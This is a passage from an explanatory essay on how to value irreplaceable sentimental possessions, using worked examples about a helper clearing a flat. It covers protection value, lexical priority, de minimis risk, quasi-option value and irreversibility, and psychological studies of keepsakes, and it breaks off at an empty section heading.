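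The general proof uses the fact that K rises more and more slowly, so its curve lies below any straight line that touches it. For the line that touches it at *y*, this gives

K(*x* − R) < K(*y*) + (*x* − R − *y*) × K′(*y*)

The left side equals L(*x*) by the definition of R, and rearranging the inequality gives R < V. The same argument applied to L gives V < C.

In the second column, V can be more than everything the owner has because it is a rate she never pays in full, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour on a two-kilometre drive. If she kept buying safety, she would grow poorer and pay less for each further point, and she would have spent only $80,000 by the time the risk was gone. Economists use the same kind of rate for the risk of death. Someone who would pay $500 to reduce her chance of dying by one in a thousand values the protection at $500,000 per unit of probability,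 even if she could never raise $500,000.

Even an owner who bets on keeping the letters may value protection highly. Suppose K(W) = ln(W), L(W) = 0.8 × ln(W) and the chance of loss is 10%. If she has $100,000 and can bet at fair odds, she would choose to have about $102,000 if she keeps the letters and $82,000 if she loses them, yet V is about $233,000. This high value depends on her being risk-averse. Cook and Graham also consider an owner for whom each extra dollar is as useful as the last, with K(W) = W and, say, L(W) = 0.8W. She bets her entire wealth on keeping the letters. Making the loss less likely raises her chance of winning the bet but reduces the payout in the same proportion, so her V is zero.

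V is also meant to exclude any benefit that protection has only because insurance is missing. Cook and Graham cite Richard Zeckhauser's example of a community without fire insurance that willingly pays $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year. If its members could pool their risks, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them. Insurance money can't replace the flat owner's letters, but if she can't insure the financial part of a loss, she may likewise pay extra for protection against it.

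The helper needs V for the taped box. The earlier estimate of $2,000 for the photographs was an R, the amount the owner would have paid to keep them. If her wealth is $100,000 and her preferences follow the logarithmic pattern, an R of $2,000 implies a V of about $2,020 and a C of about $2,041. With one chance in fifty of loss, using V instead of R adds 40 cents to the expected loss. The choice of measure matters much more for things worth a large share of a person's wealth, such as her health or her home.

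### Paying and being paid

To value something that has no market, economists usually ask people what they would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up. Many economists expected the two answers to be close unless the thing took up a large part of a person's income. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap also depends on substitutes (described in Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994, *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*). Its size depends on the ratio of two elasticities: the income elasticity, which measures how strongly demand for the thing responds to income, divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other goods can take its place. If the income elasticity is 1, the ratio is 0.1 for a thing with good substitutes and a substitution elasticity of 10, but 10 for a thing with poor substitutes and a substitution elasticity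 of 0.1.

With perfect substitutes, both answers equal the market price. As substitutes get worse, the gap grows, with no upper limit. Shogren and colleagues found, as they expected, that the two auction prices for a candy bar converged with practice, while those for safer food mostly stayed apart. *Loss of Substitutability* derives an extreme case in standard theory where imperfect substitutes make the compensation demanded infinite.

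These large gaps arise when the loss is certain. In the ln(0.2W) case, the owner would pay at most $80,000 to avoid a certain loss but would demand $400,000 to accept one. For a 1% risk of the same loss, she would pay about $1,597 to remove the risk and demand about $1,622 to accept it. An agent who imposes a small risk on someone can therefore estimate what avoiding it is worth to her without first settling whether she has a right to be free of it, though that question matters far more when the loss is certain.

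### Can compensation make people too careful?

Cook and Graham argue that making people pay full compensation for irreplaceable losses leads to too much spending on safety, because V is less than C. Suppose a removal firm has to pay C to the owner if it loses her letters. In the ln(0.2W) case, C is $400,000, so the firm gains by spending up to $4,000 to cut the chance of loss by one percentage point. The owner values that cut at about $1,609. If the firm passes its costs on to her, she pays for safety she would rather do without.

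Their second objection to full compensation is that it forces people to buy too much insurance. Customers pay for the settlements through higher prices, but the owner in this case would have chosen no cover even at a fair price. Running a compensation system also costs money.

Both arguments assume that the thing is normal. The underlying theory also assumes that people can buy insurance at a fair price, that the owner can't affect the chance of loss, and that everyone can observe that chance at no cost. The argument about safety also requires firms to expect to pay C for every loss they cause, which is doubtful because some victims never sue and others can't prove what happened. If the removal firm pays $400,000 for only 40% of the letters it loses, it pays an average of $160,000 per loss, almost exactly V. If it pays less often than that, it will spend too little on safety. It will also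 spend too little if a court awards only what the letters would sell for. Cook and Graham admit that a complete analysis would go well beyond their paper.

Compensation may also right a wrong, as Goodin holds. The owner might reasonably want $400,000 from a careless firm even though she would never have insured the letters for that amount. Cook and Graham show what such awards cost, but their argument can't determine whether the firm owes her the money.

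### When no sum is enough

Even if C is infinite, a finite amount of money can outweigh a small chance of the loss. Suppose an owner with $100,000 has utility K(W) = −100,000/W while she has the letters, and losing them would lower her utility by 1. Her utility is now −1. Without the letters it would be −2, and more money could bring it close to −1 but never all the way, so no payment would fully compensate her and C is infinite. Yet her R is $50,000 and her V is $100,000. She would pay about $990 to remove a 1% risk of losing the letters and would accept such a risk for about $1,010. This is consistent with Cook and Graham's ordering, since V can be finite when C is infinite.

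If losing the letters is infinitely bad, any chance of losing them is an infinite expected loss, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The helper would then have to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them, however much damage this did to the owner's other property. She also can't avoid the risk entirely, since she may drop the letters if she moves them, and a pipe may burst if she leaves them where they are. Every option therefore has an infinite expected loss, and she can't use the calculation to choose a safe drawer over an open window.

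Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates this with a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. All of them cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously use the safest. But if a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected utility of negative infinity, so the standard rule permits any of them.

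### Putting one good first

A more careful way to give some goods absolute importance is lexical priority, under which no amount of a lesser good outweighs the greater one. The term comes from the way a dictionary orders words. Smith gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. If the first number stands for the loss of the letters and the second for everything else, the helper compares the chances of losing the letters first, and considers the rest only if those chances are equal. This solves the doctor's problem, because a 0.00000001 chance of death now ranks as better than a 0.01 chance.

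The helper still has the same problem. If throwing out a box is even slightly riskier for the letters than opening it, she must open it, however long that takes. The two risks are almost never exactly equal, so the second number would hardly ever count.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers whether an irreplaceable loss should take priority over lesser goods whenever there is any chance of it, or only when it is certain. He tests both options on Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. Suppose a donor can either relieve poverty or fund an art school that might produce a masterpiece. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all charitable money should go to finding and training artists, since almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing one. If only certainty takes priority, the supposedly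 supreme value of masterpieces never affects a decision, because no donation is certain to produce one.

An agent can give the letters priority over any number of replaceable things without treating tiny risks to them as decisive. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* defends absolute priorities within ordinary expected utility theory, and Smith describes one way to do this, in which lesser losses count for less and less as they accumulate. Suppose losing one kitchen appliance counts as 1, a second adds ½, a third adds ¼, and so on. The total never reaches 2, however many appliances are lost. If losing the letters counts as 2, no number of appliances outweighs them when both losses are certain. But a one-in-ten chance of losing the letters counts as only 0.2, so the helper should accept that risk to save a single appliance.

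Smith objects that this device gives some people's wellbeing less weight than others' when the lesser harms fall on different people. The objection seems weaker when everything belongs to one owner, who may well care less about her hundredth kettle than her first. Still, people who believe in absolute priority would lose much of what they wanted, because saving a kettle can now count for more than avoiding a small chance of losing the letters.

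### Risks too small to count

A third option is to give the letters priority only when the chance of losing them exceeds some threshold. Many people ignore very small risks, such as the chance of killing someone on a short drive to the pharmacy. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) defines a de minimis risk as one so small that a person may legitimately ignore it.

Suppose the threshold is 1%, and two boxes each have an independent 0.9% chance of containing irreplaceable letters. The helper may throw out either box, whatever she does with the other. But throwing out both has about a 1.8% chance of losing some letters, which is above the threshold, so she may not do both. Huemer finds it paradoxical that two acts can each be permissible regardless of the other while doing both is forbidden. If she threw out a hundred such boxes, the chance of losing at least one set of letters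 would be about 60%.

One reply is to apply the threshold to everything the helper does instead of to each box. Huemer rejects the equivalent reply for criminal trials, where courts will convict some innocent people if they hold enough trials, even under a very cautious standard of proof. A helper who has cleared many flats would have to become ever more careful, and eventually couldn't throw out anything with any chance of containing letters. It is also unclear whether she should count boxes that other helpers have thrown out.

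Applying the threshold separately to each possible victim has even stranger results. Huemer imagines a soldier who may not expose any innocent person to more than a 10% risk of death. The soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. By the same reasoning, a warehouse with a 1% threshold could burn one in every two hundred boxes at random, knowing that every box held someone's only family photographs.

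The result may depend on how the helper describes the risk. Suppose there is a 1.8% chance that a box contains something irreplaceable, made up of a 0.9% chance of letters and a 0.9% chance of photographs. If she considers these risks together, the total is above the threshold, but if she considers them separately, each is below it. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that any such threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, even a person's certain death, or be impossible for people with limited information to use. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that once a risk falls below a threshold, people who use it stop responding to differences in probability and in what is at stake.

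Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. Abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does, so dividing a risk into parts no longer changes whether it counts. This might be a sensible test for the helper. Finding family papers in a taped box in someone's home wouldn't be abnormal, so she couldn't ignore that possibility even if the odds were low. Smith defends this approach against further objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

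Under lexical priority, the helper must decide how serious a loss has to be to take priority, as well as how probable. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, considers a government that defines a catastrophe as some number of patients in intensive care. If it expects to stay at least one patient below that number, a large enough economic gain can justify avoiding a lockdown. Then the least trustworthy expert in the room predicts exactly that number. Since there is some chance that he is right, no economic gain can now justify avoiding the lockdown. If the government makes the boundary vague instead, it may make cyclical choices or find that none of its options is permissible.

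Sentimental losses raise the same difficulty, because they range from a mild pity to a lasting grief with no obvious boundary between them. Stefánsson allows that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may be different in kind from near misses. He also accepts a practical defence of lexical priority from Bartha, DesRoches and Steel, who think it may work better than expected utility when people face a possible catastrophe and know too little to estimate the numbers. This defence could justify a rule such as "never throw out family letters", which spares the helper from making bad estimates and has little downside in a flat with only a few letters.

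Huemer's own solution is to give every reason a finite weight. If certainty of some loss provides a reason of weight *w*, a probability *p* of that loss provides a reason of weight *p* × *w*, which is the same as multiplying a small probability by V. In the ln(0.2W) case, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of losing the letters is worth about 16 cents to the owner, and avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance is worth a small fraction of a cent. The helper needs no threshold to disregard such chances, because almost any precaution would cost more. Even with finite weights, a large enough loss can still dominate a decision at a tiny probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that this problem affects both consequentialists and non-consequentialists. For one person's possessions, though, V is unlikely to be large enough to cause it.

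### Goods that money can't measure

Some philosophers would reject the whole procedure because they hold that some goods are incommensurable with money, meaning that no sum is better than, worse than or exactly equal to them. The spouses in Mortimer's example who are horrified by an offer for their wedding rings may think that asking for a price is a mistake, without thinking the rings are infinitely valuable.

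A simple test supports them. Suppose the owner can't say whether she would rather have her mother's letters or $5,000. If the two were exactly equal in value to her, adding $100 should make her prefer the money, but she may well remain undecided. Cook and Graham's theory assumes that she can rank any two situations, and without that assumption R and C have no exact values.

Defenders of expected utility may answer that the owner makes such comparisons whenever she acts. If she declines to spend $200 on a fireproof box that would reduce the chance of loss by one percentage point, her V appears to be less than $20,000. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because she has to choose even when two options are incommensurable, and her choice then doesn't show that she thought one was better.

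Incommensurability makes the helper's task harder but not hopeless. When two ways of storing the letters cost the same, she can choose the safer one without putting a price on the letters, and she should. When the safer choice costs more, a range of values may be enough. Suppose she is confident that the owner would pay $1,000, but not $10,000, to keep any irreplaceable things in the taped box. If the chance that it contains such things is one in fifty, or anything else above one in 200, the expected loss from throwing it out is more than the $5 cost of opening it even at the lower figure, and she should open it. If the chance is below one in 2,000, the expected loss is less than $5 even at the higher figure, and she can throw the box out. Between those odds, the range doesn't settle the matter, and she has to decide without a calculation.

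## When does being unable to undo a choice add a further cost?

So far the helper has had to decide using only what she already knew, but often she could leave a box for a week and find out more about it. If she keeps the box today, she can still throw it out next week, but once the rubbish lorry has taken it she can't get it back. So if she expects to learn something in the meantime, throwing the box out now loses the owner the chance to use what she learns. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, and it matters even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

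### Songbirds and redwoods

The idea grew out of arguments about wild places. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold complained that people who loved something without a price had to "invent subterfuges to give it economic importance" (quoted in Banzhaf 2017). He gave the example of ornithologists who tried to save songbirds by arguing, on shaky evidence, that insects would eat us up without the birds.

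John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, made such pretexts unnecessary. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), he suggested that new technology might have made it outdated to worry about saving raw materials for later generations. Technology can replace a scarce metal, but not what he called a "grand scenic wonder or a unique and fragile ecosystem." People may value such a place because they use it, or just because they are glad it exists. Resources' *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017) notes that most economists now remember the paper for its list of such reasons. On this view, wanting to preserve a valley is an economic preference like any other, and satisfying it has a cost.

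When planners decide whether to dam a valley, usually nobody knows what the valley is worth, though estimates may improve with time. Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out how this affects the decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Their example, as Sunstein recounts it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If they preserve it this year, they can still log it later, when they may know more about its value, but once they log it, nothing they learn can bring it back. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails."

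In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk.

### A box of notebooks

Suppose the helper finds a box of notebooks in a shorthand she can't read. There is a 20% chance that they contain the grandmother's recipes, worth $45 to the owner. Otherwise they are old office notes, worth nothing. Throwing the box out today would save the owner $10 in storage charges, and throwing it out next week would save her $8. Her aunt, who packed the box, is visiting next week and will say what is in it.

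If the helper forgets about the visit, she will value keeping the notebooks at 0.2 × $45, or $9. This is less than $10, so throwing them out today looks right. But if she keeps them until the aunt arrives, she can save the recipes if they are there and throw the box out if they aren't. Waiting is therefore worth

0.2 × $45 + 0.8 × $8 = $15.40

and she should wait. The quasi-option value is the difference between keeping the box with the prospect of learning and keeping it without, which is $15.40 − $9, or $6.40.

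This calculation doesn't assume a dislike of risk, since it counts every dollar the same. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* why quasi-option value is never negative. Someone who learns first can choose the better action in each case, while someone who doesn't has to choose one action for all cases, so learning first can't lower the average result. At worst, what the aunt says doesn't change the helper's choice.

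The quasi-option value depends on how likely the news is to change what she does. The table shows the most she can expect from keeping the box for a week, with and without learning. Without learning, she can still choose between keeping it for good and throwing it out next week for $8.

| Chance of recipes | Keeping, no learning | Keeping, then learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.00 | $8.74 | $0.74 |
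| 10% | $8.00 | $11.70 | $3.70 |
| 20% | $9.00 | $15.40 | $6.40 |
| 50% | $22.50 | $26.50 | $4.00 |

The prospect of learning changes her decision only when the chance of recipes is between about 5% and 22%. At 2% she should throw the box out today, because even the figure with learning is below $10. At 50% she should keep it even if the aunt never comes.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule for businesses that also works here. A business should act now only if delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. When the chance is 20%, waiting has a one in five chance of preventing a $35 mistake (losing $45 of recipes to save $10), which is worth $7. It also has a four in five chance of costing her $2 in storage charges, or $1.60 on average, so waiting is better by $5.40.

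Another of Henry's papers that year was titled *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. A small change to the example shows why it matters that the notebooks are irreplaceable. If a shop sold a copy that the owner would accept for $12, the helper could throw the box out today, collect $10, and buy the copy if the aunt said the recipes had been inside. That plan is worth $10 + 0.2 × ($45 − $12), or $16.60, which is more than waiting is worth. Throwing out the box would still be irreversible, but she could remedy its worst effect for $12. Waiting is better only if a copy would cost more than $18 or doesn't exist.

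### From the value to a decision

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a tax on the irreversible act, which corrects the judgment of someone who ignores learning. The helper who forgot about the visit compared $10 with $9. Subtracting the $6.40 tax from the $10 leaves $3.60, so she would correctly choose the $9 option.

Even with this tax, throwing out the box can be the right choice. If throwing it out today saved $16, the quasi-option value would still be $6.40, but she should throw it out, since waiting is worth only $15.40. Freeman had argued in an article that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. In the 2% row, the quasi-option value is 74 cents, but the net benefit of waiting is $8.74 − $10, a loss of $1.26.

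Economists who study business investment use a different measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made popular. It measures what waiting adds if the helper will learn, and equals the value of the best plan when waiting is possible minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. For the notebooks at 20%, this is $15.40 − $10, or $5.40. The quasi-option value instead measures what learning adds if she waits. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), building on a correction by Mensink and Requate, shows that they generally differ.

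Traeger also shows that comparing the wrong pair of numbers can lead to the wrong decision. At 10%, keeping the notebooks for good is worth $4.50, and throwing them out today is worth $5.50 more. Comparing that $5.50 with the quasi-option value of $3.70 would wrongly favor throwing them out today. It leaves out another benefit of waiting: even without the aunt's help, the helper could throw the box out next week for $8, which is $3.50 better than keeping it for good. Together, the two sums make waiting $7.20 better than keeping the notebooks for good, so the helper should wait. It is easier to compare the $11.70 value of waiting with the $10 value of throwing them out today.

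### When learning doesn't favour waiting

If the aunt cancels her visit and nobody else knows what the notebooks are, the quasi-option value is zero and the helper should throw them out today. *Quasi-option value*, part of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that there is nothing to gain from delay if it can't reduce ignorance. An agent who keeps postponing a decision "in case something turns up" should be able to say what might turn up and how it would change the decision.

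Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. An oil company may not know whether there is enough oil off the coast of California until it drills, and a cook may not know whether a batch of jam has spoiled until she opens a jar. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some irreversible action. How much action is justified depends on what the first step reveals. If one jar settles the question, the cook has no reason to open twenty. They think cases where one must act to learn are less common in environmental policy than they seem, because the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy. A biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling the trees. Likewise, the helper learns nothing about the notebooks by throwing them out.

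Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that when a choice is all or nothing, as in the cases so far, the prospect of better information never makes an irreversible act more attractive. But when the agent can choose how much to hold back, that prospect can lead it to hold back either more or less.

Epstein's condition concerns the benefit of holding back one more unit. Let J(*x*, *b*) be the best result the agent can expect later if she holds back *x* now and has beliefs *b* when she next chooses, and let J*ₓ* be what one more unit adds to that result. Better information spreads out the beliefs she might end up with, moving them closer to certainty in one direction or the other, but leaves their average unchanged. If J*ₓ* is a convex function of her beliefs, meaning that its graph curves upwards, this spread raises its average and she should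 hold back at least as much as before. If it is concave, she should hold back no more than before. If it is neither, the effect depends on which information she expects.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland but can't turn a road back into a farm. An extra acre left unpaved now is worth nothing later if the planner decides to pave it anyway. Otherwise, its value is linear in the planner's beliefs. Since the value never falls below zero, its graph is flat at zero and then bends upward into a sloped line. This bend satisfies the condition for caution, so a planner who expects better information should pave less now.

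Saving money is different, even though spending it is irreversible. Suppose someone has $60 to divide between this year and next. One of a thousand ventures will quadruple her money, and the other 999 will lose it all. Her savings will earn nothing unless she finds out which one will succeed. If she won't find out, she saves $30. If she will, she has a reason to save more, because each dollar saved will go further, and a reason to save less, because she can provide for next year with a smaller sum.

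Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money becomes less useful to her as she gets richer. If it is ½, she saves $48. If it is 2, she saves $20, so the prospect of learning leads her to spend $10 more this year. If it is 1, as with the logarithmic utility used earlier for the letters, she saves $30 with or without the prospect of learning. Epstein found the same pattern in a fuller model, with 1 as the dividing line.

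This matters for environmental policy because burning fuel is in some ways like spending savings. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied the use of a good that may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how much. They found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if a person's "prudence", which measures how strongly uncertainty makes her save, is more than twice her absolute risk aversion. For the utility functions in the savings example, this again means a relative risk aversion below 1.

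Later work has narrowed the exception somewhat. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Some evidence also suggests that people behave as Henry's theory predicts. In the laboratory study *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, subjects who expected more information before their later choices started with less irreversible positions.

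The exception seems to matter little when deciding what to throw out of a flat. The person in the example saves less because learning makes the remaining money more productive, so they need less of it. Learning what is in one box doesn't usually make the owner's other boxes a better substitute for it. The helper's problem is closer to the planner's problem with the farmland, where the prospect of learning favours caution.

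### Irreversible waiting

In the notebook example, waiting cost at most $2, but it may cost much more, and the loss may be just as permanent as throwing out the box. Suppose the only dry cupboard in the flat is full of notebooks, so the grandmother's quilt will have to stay on a damp floor for the next week if the helper waits. If the damp has a 3% chance of ruining the quilt, and avoiding each percentage point of that risk is worth $2, waiting costs another $6. Waiting is then worth $9.40 instead of $15.40, and the helper should throw the notebooks out today.

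Sunstein's point that even an afternoon of tennis is irreversible applies to waiting as well, so it is also an objection to any simple rule against irreversible harm. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, it permanently loses the oil it would have had in those years. An agent therefore can't decide between acting and waiting by asking which is irreversible, since both are in some respect.

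Economists usually avoid this problem by looking at sunk costs, which nobody can recover. But either choice can involve sunk costs. Richard Posner has argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are like buying an option, because they make it cheaper to slow global warming later if it proves dangerous. Sunstein replies that money spent on cutting emissions is also unrecoverable, and that the cuts may push countries towards nuclear power, which has irreversible risks too. He nonetheless thinks the irreversible losses from climate change justify greater investment in cutting emissions. The decision depends on the size and likelihood of the losses from each choice.

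The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying may also gradually reduce the benefit of acting or mean missing the only good opportunity. The helper would lose her best option if she held the letters for a week to keep her options open and the owner moved again in that time.

Keeping options open isn't always desirable. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would misuse his freedom when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein uses the story to argue that commitment, like flexibility, can be valuable. An owner who has put off clearing her flat for ten years might reasonably want a helper who sets a deadline. Flexibility may also benefit one person and burden another. Sunstein notes that strict rules to protect future choices can burden poor countries the most.

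### Lost options and lost tigers

Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of calling a loss irreversible. People sometimes mean that an option is lost, as in Arrow and Fisher's forest, and sometimes that the lost thing was different in kind from anything that could replace it. If tigers died out, the people who mourned them would still be upset even if the world had finished its research before acting.

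The two meanings of irreversibility call for different responses. It may be worth paying extra now to keep an option open, and an agent can at least try to estimate how much. The other meaning, which Sunstein explains in terms of incommensurability, doesn't produce an amount. People have to remember what kind of thing they are giving up when they make a trade. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the distinction to medicine and public health.

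The tiger example concerns the protection value V, which is what a small cut in the chance of loss is worth per unit of probability, as far as money can express such a loss at all. V is separate from the quasi-option value, and either can be large when the other is small. The mother's letters have a high V but a quasi-option value close to zero, because the helper already knows that the owner wants them and is unlikely to hear anything next week that would make it right to throw them out. The notebooks are worth at most $45 to the owner, but what the aunt says about them could easily change the decision.

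If there is a 20% chance that the notebooks contain recipes, the helper can add the two kinds of value because they don't overlap. The expected value of the recipes is $9, and the expected saving from throwing out the notebooks if they are worthless is 0.8 × $8, or $6.40. The total is $15.40.

At 10% they do overlap. Without learning, her best plan for a box she kept this week would be to throw it out next week, saving $8. The quasi-option value of $3.70 is the expected gain from rescuing the recipes instead, 0.1 × ($45 − $8). If she adds another 0.1 × $45 because the recipes are precious, she counts their value twice and values waiting at $16.20 instead of $11.70. If throwing the box out today saved $14, she would then wrongly keep it.

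She would also double-count if she worked out the whole plan at $15.40 and then added $6.40 because throwing out the box is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann warn that quasi-option value isn't a separate benefit for an analyst who has already taken learning into account. The OECD quotes Freeman and colleagues, who similarly say that someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

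The owner's own valuation may already include this further cost. If she knows that her aunt is visiting, and the helper asks how much she would pay to stop the box going out today, her answer should be about $5.40, the whole advantage of waiting. There is some evidence that people think this way. The OECD describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. The researchers estimated that, to commit to an improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more, people would need compensation of over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

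Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's forests, but that the quasi-option value mattered considerably less than estimating the forests' ordinary values correctly, including their benefits to the rest of the world. The same may be true in the flat. If the helper guessed that the recipes were worth $45 but the owner would value them at $450, keeping the notebooks is worth $90 even if the aunt never comes.

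## What do studies of sentimental value show?

The helper can't tell by looking at the notebooks whether the recipes are worth $45 to the owner or $450. She has to guess which things in the flat the owner would refuse to see replaced, and how much losing one of them would matter. Psychologists and consumer researchers have studied how people feel about their possessions, and their findings help a good deal with the first guess but much less with the second. The sums people name also depend on whether they are buying or selling, how the researcher words the question, and possibly their mood.

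### Presents after Christmas

Most pleasures fade as people get used to them, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. In the seven studies of *Sentimental value and its influence on hedonic adaptation* (2015), Yang Yang and Jeff Galak investigated whether sentimental value slows this process. They defined sentimental value much as Fletcher does, as value that comes from a thing's associations rather than its features. Yang's doctoral thesis on the same research, *Sentimental Value and Its Influence on Hedonic Adaptation* (2015), reports that this definition largely matched what ordinary consumers mean by the phrase.

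One study compared Christmas presents with things people had bought for themselves in the same season. Konner (2015) reports in *What Economists Fail to See in the Act of Gift-Giving* that the purchases gave their owners less and less happiness over 45 days, but the presents kept their effect. Yang, summarizing the study more cautiously, says only that people got used to the presents more slowly. Presents and purchases usually differ in other ways too, since someone might buy herself a blender and receive a scarf. Two further studies therefore used the same items in both conditions, and a third created sentimental value in the laboratory and followed its effect for up to nine months. In these studies too, people got used to items with sentimental value more slowly. The value of an item's features faded for all items, while sentimental value usually didn't.

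People clearing out a home often get rid of anything nobody has used for a year. That rule works for a kettle, whose value to its owner depends on what it does, but works badly for the grandmother's mantel clock, which stopped years ago and may matter to its owner as much as ever. However, the nine months studied are too short to establish that sentimental value lasts for the decades people keep heirlooms.

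Yang also found that the number of associations a thing has with an important person, event or time determines how much sentimental value it has and how slowly people get used to it. If the clock belonged to the grandmother, was a wedding present and appears in several family photographs, the helper has more reason for care than if it had only one of these links. But the helper can see only the links that left a trace, and the owner may remember many others.

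The Blog of the APA piece follows Yang and Galak in separating sentimental objects that remind us of a person from those that remind us of an experience, such as souvenirs from a trip. A helper who looks only for links to people would miss the sentimental value of a pebble kept from a beach.

Jones and Martin (2006) found that people valued objects they had chosen for the memories they brought back significantly more than other objects. The link to a memory mattered more than an object's financial or social importance, and the pattern held across age and gender. This is further evidence that the helper can't rely on price when sorting the things in the flat.

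The helper can't treat every useless thing as a keepsake. According to an article on The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research, American homes contain an average of at least 50 unused items, and people often keep things without sentimental value out of frugality. If the owner has kept something long after it stopped being useful, the helper has a reason to look at it more closely, but it may just be an old toaster that the owner meant to repair.

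### A machine that copies toys

Grau only predicted how people would react to a duplicate of a friend, but Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested something similar with children's toys in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). They showed children aged three to six a machine that seemed to copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen supplied the replicas.

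A quarter of the children refused to let a machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. Most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Live Science's *Even Grown-Ups Need Security Blankets* reports that with most other toys, the children didn't care whether they got the original or the duplicate. They were more willing to have a favourite toy replaced than something they were attached to, so liking something very much doesn't necessarily mean refusing a substitute.

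Some children may have refused out of caution. A child who isn't sure the machine works risks more by putting in her blanket than by putting in a toy car, even if she would be happy with a perfect copy. But caution doesn't easily explain why children wanted the original back once the machine seemed to have worked.

In a second experiment, six-year-olds saw a metal goblet and its copy. When the researchers said the goblet was special because it was made of precious metal, the children thought the copy was worth the same. When they said it had once belonged to the Queen, the children often valued the original more. Hood and Bloom compare this to a belief in an invisible "essence" that a machine can't copy. A simpler explanation is that the children cared which goblet the Queen had owned. Under either explanation, the children who valued the original more did so because of its past.

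The kinds of history that adults value in an object vary between countries. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* compared how respondents in the United States and India valued originals and identical duplicates. About 30 people from each country rated each object, and the table gives the average ratings.

| Object | US, original | US, duplicate | India, original | India, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
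| Celebrity's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Both groups clearly preferred a real dinosaur bone and a real moon rock. Only the Americans clearly preferred the sweater the celebrity had owned. The Indian respondents' difference of 11 points could be chance in a sample this small, or a real but weaker preference. None of these objects was a family keepsake, so the results don't show that Indian owners care less about keepsakes. But they do suggest that a helper could be wrong to assume that an owner from another culture will treasure the same things the helper does.

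### Proof that it happened

*Indexicality and the verification function of irreplaceable possessions* (Grayson and Shulman, 2000) offers an explanation of why a copy fails to replace the original. In the theory of signs, an index is a sign with a real connection to what it stands for, as a footprint has to the foot that made it. The paper's two studies support the idea that irreplaceable possessions are indexes that let people verify moments from their own past. For example, a concert ticket is evidence that its owner was at the concert, but a perfect reprint of the ticket is not.

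This fits Matthes's view that we value historical things for their connection with the past. It also explains why an outsider can easily guess wrong about which objects matter to someone, since people choose which moments to verify. An owner may have kept a bus ticket from the day she met her husband but not minded losing her degree certificate.

Wear is one sign of a real connection that a stranger can see. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Presents with presence* describes three experiments in which Ali Tezer and colleagues tested why people like heirlooms as gifts. They separated an heirloom's ability to remind people of someone from the feeling that it still holds something of its previous owner. Participants valued an object more if its previous owner had used it rather than merely owned it, because it seemed to hold more of that person's presence. So a grandmother's worn rolling pin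 may matter more than her unopened box of napkins. Participants also appreciated a new item more if the researchers presented it as a future heirloom, so an unworn object may still be precious. All three experiments measured how much people appreciated a gift, which is only indirect evidence of how much they would mind losing it.

### The same toy, attached in different ways

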